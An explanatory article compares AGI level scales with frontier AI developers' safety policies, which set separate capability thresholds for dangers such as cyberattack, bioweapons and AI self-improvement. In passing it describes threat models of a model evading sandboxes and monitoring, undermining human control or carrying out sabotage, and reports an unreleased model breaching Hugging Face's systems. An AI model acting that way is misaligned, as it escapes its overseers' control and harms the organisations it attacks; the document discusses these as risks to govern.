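# Why AGI scales have a few general levels and AI safety policies have separate thresholds for each danger

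## What are AGI levels and AI risk thresholds?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that could do most of the mental work people do, unlike a chess program or a speech transcriber, which does one job. People disagree about the exact definition. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has defined AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). A system can partly meet such a standard, so several groups have divided progress toward AGI into stages. An AGI scale describes this progress as an ordered list of broad stages of general ability, called levels.

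The companies that build the most capable models also publish safety policies, which are their rules on severe risks. Rather than grading general ability, a safety policy takes each severe danger separately, such as cyberattack, and sets out what a model would have to be able to do before that danger became serious. Each danger is called a risk domain, and the stated ability is called a capability threshold. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must respond as the policy specifies. Developers also use "level" for the steps of severity within one risk domain, so the Critical level in cybersecurity is not comparable to Level 3 of an AGI scale, which grades general ability.

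### Two scales from one company

OpenAI has used both kinds. On 9 July 2024 it showed its staff five levels of progress toward AGI, which it planned to share later with investors and others outside the company, according to PYMNTS, which cited a Bloomberg report. The levels, from lowest to highest, are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) defines each in one line, and Quartz adds that an agent can act for "several days" on behalf of its user. At the time OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and thought it was close to level 2.

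Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had proposed its own scale the year before. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) offered it as "a common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress". The scale has six levels, from 0 for systems without AI to 5 for systems that outperform every human. Most of the levels in between are defined by percentiles of skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes level 3 as requiring 90th-percentile performance across most tasks.

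OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead covers three separate risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each domain has two thresholds, High and Critical. The policy concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

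Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 3.3, which took effect in May 2026, has separate thresholds for dangers such as novel chemical or biological weapons and automated AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as capability levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes mitigating measures.

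### How a risk threshold works

Cybersecurity is a good domain for following a threshold from start to finish because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, recently crossed one.

A developer begins with a threat model, a description of how a particular actor or the AI model itself could cause a particular harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to severe cyber harm. Malicious people might use Astra to attack well-defended systems, or Astra might take harmful actions that nobody authorised, with no malicious user involved.

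The capability threshold then sets how capable a model must be before those routes become a serious concern. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

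To find out whether a model has reached that point, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests or expert assessments of whether the model has a given ability. OpenAI used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop attacks from known vulnerabilities, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments against a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

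These results persuaded OpenAI that Astra had crossed the threshold, but deciding whether test scores meet a threshold takes judgement. In August 2026, a few weeks before the final decision, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that the company could not rule out critical capabilities. The judgement is even less certain in biology, where OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution after the model passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests. OpenAI says laboratory studies may change that conclusion. A High rating can therefore mean either that the developer has shown that a model has an ability or that it was not comfortable assuming the model lacks it.

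When a model crosses a threshold, its developer applies safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. OpenAI trained Astra, for example, to refuse harmful cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round those refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

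### What each kind of statement tells a reader

When someone reports that a model is at stage 3 of OpenAI's AGI scale, listeners learn that it can take actions, perhaps for days at a time, and that its maker ranks it above chatbots and systems that only solve problems. That is a lot of information for one digit, and journalists and investors can repeat it without defining technical terms. But listeners don't learn which tasks the model is good at, or whether several days of unsupervised action could include breaking into a hospital's network. They also don't learn what anyone should do about it, because the scale's one-line definitions don't assign duties at any stage.

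"This model is at Critical in cybersecurity" identifies an ability more exactly than an AGI level does, and it brings obligations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. For Critical in cybersecurity, the 2025 policy also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

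In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, strengthened its protections, and then concluded that the protections were sufficient. Under the company's policy, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A "Critical" rating therefore means that a demanding rule applies, but readers need other evidence to judge how strictly OpenAI applied it.

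The cyber rating also doesn't show how capable the model is in other domains. Section 10 of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. A list like this, with a result for each domain and no overall grade, is a capability profile.

OpenAI still uses the labels, though it is changing the policy behind them. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, as its models approached or crossed thresholds first set out there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical under its safety framework, up from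 High for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### More levels or more domains

A designer can make a scale finer in two ways. One is to add levels to the existing scale, such as a stage between reasoners and agents. The other is to keep that scale, add a separate one for each domain, and grade a model on all of them.

Google DeepMind's scale has six levels of general ability. OpenAI's policy has six thresholds, High and Critical in each of three domains. A model can be below High, at High or at Critical in each domain, and the three results can combine in any way, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles.

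(Strictly, six levels need only five lines to separate them, and six lines on a single scale would make seven grades. The gap between seven and 27 is still wide.)

A developer that sets *k* thresholds in each of *d* domains has to define *d* × *k* thresholds in total and can distinguish (*k* + 1)^*d* profiles. The same number of thresholds on a single scale gives only *d* × *k* + 1 grades. Adding two thresholds to a single scale adds two grades, whereas adding a domain with two thresholds triples the number of profiles.

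| Arrangement | Lines to define | Results it can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| One scale with six levels | 5 | 6 |
| One scale with six lines | 6 | 7 |
| Three domains, two thresholds each | 6 | 27 |
| Three domains, three thresholds each | 9 | 64 |
| Four domains, two thresholds each | 8 | 81 |

The 27 profiles are possible combinations, and models need not exist for all of them. A developer whose models only improve, crossing one threshold at a time from below High in every domain to Critical in every domain, would pass through just seven profiles, the same as the number of grades on a single scale with six thresholds. The designer of a single scale has to choose the order of those thresholds in advance, while separate domains leave it open. Six thresholds, two in each of three domains, can be crossed in 90 different orders, because High must come before Critical within a domain but there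 is no fixed order between domains.

Some profiles also cannot be ranked against each other. If one model is at Critical in cybersecurity and below High in biology, and another has the reverse results, the thresholds give no way to tell which is more advanced. To give each model a single grade, someone would have to decide how much each danger counts.

Developers have mostly added domains to their safety policies. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI split up an older category, model autonomy. It made AI self-improvement a domain with thresholds and kept under research the abilities to act over long periods without direction and to survive and spread independently. The same revision reduced the levels within each domain to High and Critical. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour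 on a large scale.

This pattern has exceptions. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added levels in certain domains, called Tracked Capability Levels, to spot less extreme risks sooner. AGI scales can also have more than one dimension. Morris and colleagues grade narrow systems separately from general ones, so AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, ranks very high as a narrow system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. This taxonomy is also divided by domain, but its domains are kinds of ability rather than kinds of danger.

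Most AGI scales have five or six levels on one line, although the same effort spread over a few domains would distinguish far more cases. AI safety policies instead set separate thresholds for each danger. The difference must come partly from what people use each scale for. It also depends on whether dangerous abilities rise in step with general ability. If they do, one grade predicts the rest of the profile fairly well, and extra domains add little. If they don't, a single grade can hide the one result that calls for action. Even when separate grades are useful, somebody has to define every level or threshold, test for it and explain it to people who will remember one number at most. It is also unclear whether an intermediate stage, or an early-warning level set below a capability threshold, would lead anyone to act sooner.

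## Why do AGI scales have only five or six levels?

The Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, explains why progress toward AGI needs levels, but not why it uses six. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, says it used five levels in its own AI scales so that people outside the field could understand them. Most other explanations are inferences from how the scales look, and some are much more convincing than others.

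### Google DeepMind's six levels

In a 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. Two of these shaped the form of the scale: a definition should consider both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do, and it should describe the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. The other four are to measure abilities rather than inner workings, mental rather than physical tasks, potential rather than deployment, and tasks that people value in real life.

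The result is a grid with rows for performance levels and columns for narrow and general systems. The examples come from the paper and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
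| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches or exceeds on most tasks. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading chat models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Level 1 overall.

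The paper has a second scale for autonomy, also numbered 0 to 5. At 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4, AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and at 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to allow. Morris and colleagues list example risks for each step, such as over-trust when AI acts as a consultant and concentration of power when it acts as an agent. They kept ability and autonomy separate instead of combining them into one longer scale, so the scheme can describe a very capable system that people deliberately give little autonomy.

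### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI doesn't use percentiles to define its five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The most specific definition is for reasoners, which PYMNTS says can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. ForkLog, a technology news site, adds that they must do this without access to tools. It also reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI would study feedback and might adjust the levels over time.

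The list doesn't mark the point at which a system becomes AGI, as Goldman noted in her headline. Its stages also don't match Google DeepMind's, so "level 3" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. "Agents" are the third of OpenAI's five stages, whereas "AI as an Agent" is the highest level on DeepMind's autonomy scale, and Morris and colleagues expected it to require a Virtuoso system or better.

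### A template from driving

Both scales resemble J3016, a standard from the engineering organization SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving. A level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 car helps with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4 no human needs to take over under those conditions, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

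Morris and colleagues cite the driving automation standard J3016 as their precedent. They write that its adoption "allowed for clear discussions of policy and progress relating to autonomous vehicles", and they see similar value in levels of AGI. This argument supports having levels, but it would support four or nine about as well as six. Still, both schemes run from 0 to 5 and start with no automation, so Morris and colleagues probably took the format along with the idea. OpenAI's stages start at 1, and any link between them and J3016 is a guess.

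A borrowed template can't fully explain the number of levels, because other templates were available. The paper also cites older research on automation by Thomas Sheridan, whose best-known list, from 1978, has ten levels. It departs from that tradition because Sheridan's levels describe how much control a designer hands over to a computer, while its own scale is meant to describe how people and AI work together. It doesn't give the number of levels as a reason.

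J3016 also resembles the autonomy scale more than the performance scale. Each step in the driving standard changes how the person and the machine divide the work, which a move from the 90th to the 99th percentile on the performance scale does not do by itself.

### Steps that people recognise

A percentile scale could have a hundred levels, but a few are easier to understand. Lines at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles mean that a system does better than a typical skilled person, nine in ten skilled people, or 99 in a hundred. "Competent" and "Expert" are also ordinary words. Adding lines at the 75th and 95th percentiles would require more names, and few readers would understand the difference between, say, "Expert" and "Senior Expert".

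The levels also match existing definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at Virtuoso and several other well-known ones at Competent. The view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI fits Emerging. Morris and colleagues present this as an advantage of using levels. I infer that it also kept the number of levels down, because a further level between Competent and Expert would match no definition that they discuss.

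Finer levels would also be harder to test. If testers compared a system at the 90th percentile with 100 skilled adults on some task, it would beat about 90 of them, but it could easily beat 84 or 96 depending on who took part. A system at the 95th percentile would usually beat between 91 and 99. These ranges overlap so much that one such test often couldn't tell the two systems apart. Even the existing top levels have this problem. A system at exactly the 99th percentile would beat all 100 people about 37% of the time, and so appear Superhuman.

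### How many steps people can tell apart

Psychological research on how many categories a rating scale should have offers some support for short scales. *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) traces the usual argument to a 1956 article by George Miller, who suggested that people can distinguish seven items, plus or minus two, when they judge magnitudes on a single dimension.

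The experiments behind that idea used simple sensations. Listeners who had to identify tones by pitch made no mistakes with two or three tones, few with four, and many with five or more. On average, they could sort pitches into about six classes without error. For other sensations, the number ranged from about four for strengths of salt solution to between 10 and 15 for positions along a line.

Preston and Colman tested rating scales more directly. They asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to rate five aspects of the service, such as promptness, at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated all five aspects on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings to show how stable their answers were. Participants also scored each scale from 0 to 100 for how quick it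 was to use and how well it let them express their feelings.

| Points on the scale | Test–retest reliability | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

In Preston and Colman's study, scales with two, three or four points did worst on most measures. They concluded that 7, 9 or 10 points are generally preferable and that the popularity of five-point scales seems "less justified". But five-point scales did not differ significantly from longer ones in test–retest reliability, so the case against them is weaker than that conclusion suggests. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) recommends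 between four and seven points and finds little gain beyond seven.

Five or six levels therefore fall within a reasonable range, but this research doesn't explain why AGI scales have so few. It concerns people giving quick opinions without written definitions of each point, whereas someone grading an AI system can read the definitions, run tests and take a month over it. People also cope well with longer ordered lists they have learned, such as the twelve grades of school. None of the AGI scales' designers cites this research as a reason for the number of levels, and a few more levels would also have been consistent with it.

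The older experiments help more with the choice between adding levels and adding domains. Listeners who rated sounds on six features, including pitch, loudness and location, with five possible values for each, could reliably identify about 150 kinds of sound. By pitch alone they could identify only about six, although they judged each feature more accurately on its own than in combination. If reading scales is like judging sounds, people can take in more detail from several coarse scales than from one fine one.

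### Putting uneven systems in order

Each stage added to a single scale is another claim about which abilities come first, and AI systems don't always gain abilities in the same order. OpenAI places innovators, which Axios describes as AI that can aid in invention, three stages above chatbots. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, arguably aids invention already, although it can't hold a conversation.

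Google DeepMind's scale avoids some of this by using the same kind of measure at each level, but it still combines many results into one grade. To be graded at a level, a system must reach it on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately don't fix the proportion, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also leave the list of tasks to future work.

A model's level can depend heavily on that proportion. For example, a hypothetical model might perform at the 95th percentile on 40% of tasks, at the 60th on another 30%, and at the 20th on the rest. If "most" means more than half, the model is Competent, because it reaches the required 50th percentile on 70% of tasks. If "most" means 80%, it drops to Emerging. On a scale with a level for every ten percentiles, the same change would drop the model four levels, from the 60th percentile to the 20th. The extra levels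 would make the grade look more precise without settling what "most" means, which is the main source of disagreement.

This is a good reason not to subdivide a single scale, although it is again an inference. The paper does recommend that developers publish the mix of performance levels in a model's documentation, alongside the overall grade. The mix matters less if abilities tend to rise together. Other researchers have tried to capture it with percentage scores or cognitive profiles.

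### What anyone would do with a finer grade

The driving levels specify whether people have to watch the road. AGI levels don't assign comparable duties, so a broad level does little harm. When OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release in 2026, it based the decision on a cybersecurity threshold, and the decision would have been the same whether the model was classed as an agent or an innovator.

Morris and colleagues intended each level to come with benchmarks, a list of the risks it introduces and changes in how people work with AI. They suggest, for example, that Expert systems would bring job displacement, and that the most extreme risks would probably emerge at Virtuoso and Superhuman. But they don't attach required responses to these forecasts, and they call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. Separating the 95th percentile from the 90th serves little purpose until someone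 would act differently at the two.

Designers feel no pressure to add levels to AGI scales because reaching a level has no consequences. That doesn't explain why they stopped at five or six, and J3016 shows that a scale with consequences can be just as short. When levels carry duties, designers have a reason to start a new level wherever the required response changes, but there may be only a few such places.

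### Nine domains, five levels each

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are a useful test of these explanations because they rate AI on nine human abilities separately but still use only five levels for each. The OECD released them on 3 June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. Three of the abilities concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge (which includes learning and memory) and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), which the OECD groups with critical thinking. Each scale runs from 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to 5, for AI that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

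The OECD's nine scales have five levels each, so they can distinguish 5^9, or about 1.95 million, profiles. This takes four dividing lines per scale, or 36 in total. On a single scale, 36 lines would give only 37 grades. With nine scales, the OECD had little need for more levels to tell systems apart.

*Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says the OECD chose five levels mainly to show progress in a way that outsiders could understand, with clear qualitative differences between levels. The chapter criticises Google DeepMind's top level, "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and hard to measure. It proposes level 5 on all nine OECD scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence.

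Five levels leave out some detail, as the first ratings show. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 in everything else. The experts thought that language models were right on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language, but the published grade is 3. In social interaction, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both get a 2, even though GPT-4o has a strong memory for social information and no body, while AIBO has a body, basic perception and much weaker problem-solving.

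The OECD splits general ability into nine domains but still uses only five levels in each. If uneven abilities were the main obstacle to finer scales, the split should have made room for more levels, so this counts against that explanation. But the split removed only part of the obstacle, because GPT-4o and AIBO show that abilities are also uneven within a single domain.

A shortage of evidence is probably another reason. Many of the abilities, particularly social interaction and creativity, don't yet have formal tests, so the OECD uses expert judgement to fill the gaps. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, while the higher ones rely more on experts' estimates. Using ten levels per domain would mostly have required the same experts to make finer judgements.

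A few levels are also enough for one practical use of the scales. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 paper, compares AI's abilities in the nine domains with what each occupation requires and calculates the gap. A small gap means that current AI nearly has the abilities the job requires. A single grade for general ability couldn't show whether AI falls short of a job's requirements in dexterity or in social skill.

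The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but in July 2026 its summary page still presented the indicators as a beta version. It plans to cover more capabilities and add more indicators, and it has drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which it left out of the beta. It may also extend the scales beyond human ability. It has announced no plan to divide the existing five levels more finely.

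## Why do safety policies set a separate threshold for each danger?

AI developers divide their safety policies by type of harm, whereas the OECD divides general ability into human skills such as language and vision. Each threshold in a safety policy marks the point at which a model could help cause one kind of disaster. Disasters differ in who might cause them, which abilities they require and how they could be prevented, so a single threshold would be too low for some and too high for others.

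### From a harm to a threshold

Google DeepMind's policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1), identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines a Critical Capability Level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to lead to that harm. OpenAI and Anthropic reason in much the same way. Biological weapons are a good example of this reasoning.

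To set a threshold, a developer starts with a harm of a certain size. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic is particularly concerned with weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

The developer then works out how that harm could come about and who would cause it. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The team would have to design a biological or chemical agent, check that it works, prepare it for use and spread it. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle today is scarce expertise, because the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

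That obstacle determines the threshold. A model crosses the threshold if the team could complete the whole path using the model in place of the specialist. A high score on a chemistry exam wouldn't be enough, but a model could cross even if it were very bad at poetry or driving.

A threshold should require the smallest set of abilities that makes the path possible. If a developer includes an ability the path doesn't need, a dangerous model can stay below the threshold. Leaving out a necessary ability means that harmless models will trigger safeguards, which can be expensive. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

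An overall grade is a poor way to tell whether a model has all the abilities that a path to harm requires. Suppose a path needs four abilities, each at a score of at least 70 out of 100. A model that scores 95, 95, 95 and 20 has an average of about 76, but it can't complete the path. A model that scores 70 on all four can complete it, despite its lower average. In practice, people can supply some of the abilities a model lacks, so developers specify whether they have a novice or an expert team in mind.

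Next, the developer needs a test. OpenAI's biological evaluations follow five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea through acquiring materials to release, and include practical problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. Automated tests have pass marks set in advance, and OpenAI can follow these tests with expert testing or laboratory studies. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

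The developer also has to choose safeguards that would block the path, and these can differ even for similar weapons if the attackers differ. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends protections that would stop even well-resourced attackers from reliably getting around a model's restrictions or stealing its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can remove its safeguards. Anthropic has another threshold for known types of weapon, where it worries about individuals and small groups with basic technical training and recommends precautions against opportunistic theft.

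(These are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. It doesn't promise to follow all of them regardless of what its competitors do.)

### Which dangers qualify

Many harms are too small, too familiar or too hard to test for this treatment. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
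- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale the policy covers.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale or cost, or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it from following.

Even a very severe danger, such as nuclear weapons, can be left without a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its "research categories", which it studies but doesn't give High and Critical thresholds. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so outsiders can't study the risk fully, and that a weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI doesn't have a good way to measure how much a model adds to the danger, which is still as severe as before.

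The criteria also explain why OpenAI split up "model autonomy". OpenAI thought that faster AI research posed a plausible, new and potentially irremediable risk of its own, and had separate tests for that risk. It judged that the threat models for long-range autonomy (acting for long periods without direction) and for independent survival and copying weren't yet mature enough for thresholds. With a single autonomy grade, a strong result in automated research could have been mistaken for an ability to escape and spread.

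Separate thresholds can miss dangers that arise when abilities combine. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Its policy partly covers this by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High or Critical in any tracked domain.

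A list of separate thresholds needs rules for combinations of dangers, or it can miss a danger that no single threshold describes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a real case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Different dangers call for different safeguards

Google recommends a level of security for each of its five Critical Capability Levels. The security levels follow a framework from RAND, an American research organization, and higher numbers mean protection against more capable attackers. Google added level 2+, which starts from RAND's second level and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

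| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Cyberattack | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
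| Accelerated AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, although the weights alone are less useful than the whole research system |
| Automated AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach abilities far beyond the other levels |

Three of the five levels have the same security recommendation, level 2+, but Google has reason to keep them separate. It reached that recommendation by different arguments, and any one of them could change without the others. For example, better automated cyber-defence would not make a pathogen less dangerous. Google also says it may adjust its recommendations if comparable models are already available with weaker security.

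The other safeguards differ more clearly. For misuse, Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases a model outside the company. For AI research and misalignment, the requirement also covers high-risk use inside Google, because a model could cause harm there without any outside user.

The evidence also differs from one danger to another. Attackers might work harder than Google's testers to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, so misuse tests need to be conservative. For AI research, Google doesn't expect outsiders to put in much more effort than it does, so it can also look at how much its own research has sped up.

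OpenAI's High threshold also has different consequences in each of its three domains, so the label alone doesn't tell a reader which rules apply. In biology, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse at High. In cybersecurity, it requires these plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. In AI self-improvement, the table of thresholds lists only security controls as a requirement, and OpenAI presents High as a point by which it should have made real progress on its preparations for Critical.

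### The thresholds in three policies

The table below covers version 2 of OpenAI's policy (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google's (April 2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's (July 2026). The table groups Anthropic's two weapons thresholds into one domain.

| Policy | Risk domain | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
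| | Cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
| | AI self-improvement | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates AI research |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Tracked: help that creates a material risk of significant harm. Critical: help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
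| | Cyberattack | Critical: help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| | Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory): substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| | AI research and misalignment | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control. Critical: substantially accelerates AI progress. Critical: can automate any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
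| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Known types: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Novel types: substitutes for scarce experts |
| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| | Automated research and development | Fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams |

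OpenAI has six thresholds in three domains, Google has seven in four, and Anthropic has four in three. No domain has more than three thresholds. Google labels all five of its critical levels "level 1", and its current policy has no level 2.

Even these short lists of thresholds allow many combinations. If a model always reaches the lower weapons threshold before the higher one, Anthropic's four thresholds allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Google's seven thresholds allow 72 if models also reach its two AI research levels in order and stealth can develop separately.

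Developers have less reason to add more thresholds within a domain. Each new threshold needs its own threat model and tests, and it should change what the developer does. OpenAI's High thresholds cover abilities that significantly increase existing risks, while its Critical thresholds cover abilities that create new kinds of threat without a ready precedent. The developer's main duties also differ between the two levels. Adding a third threshold halfway between them would require identifying another duty that should begin there.

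The companies set their thresholds at different levels, even when the thresholds have similar names. One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is that it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, provided that the doubling plausibly comes largely from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If progress normally multiplies a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

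So a company moving at three times its normal pace could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's test of speed. This comparison is rough because the two thresholds use different baselines and measures, and each can also be crossed in another way. Anthropic says that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed flat for other reasons.

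The policies also leave out different dangers. Anthropic's has no separate cyber threshold, so the cyber abilities that put Astra at Critical under OpenAI's policy wouldn't by themselves put a model over any threshold in Anthropic's. They might help a model reach Anthropic's sabotage threshold, but that also depends on how much people rely on the model and what they give it access to.

OpenAI's rows may soon be out of date. When it published version 2, OpenAI expected to update the policy again before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, but when it placed Astra at Critical two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 policy. No replacement seems to have appeared by the beginning of December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, mentions work on a framework for safety cases (structured arguments,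 backed by evidence, about a system's risks), but contains early guidelines rather than a new list of thresholds.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's policy included persuasion as a domain, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions from society or at the level of whole systems, and gave as examples its work on standards and state laws for tracing where AI-generated content comes from. It also said that persuasion didn't meet the criteria of a policy limited to severe harm.

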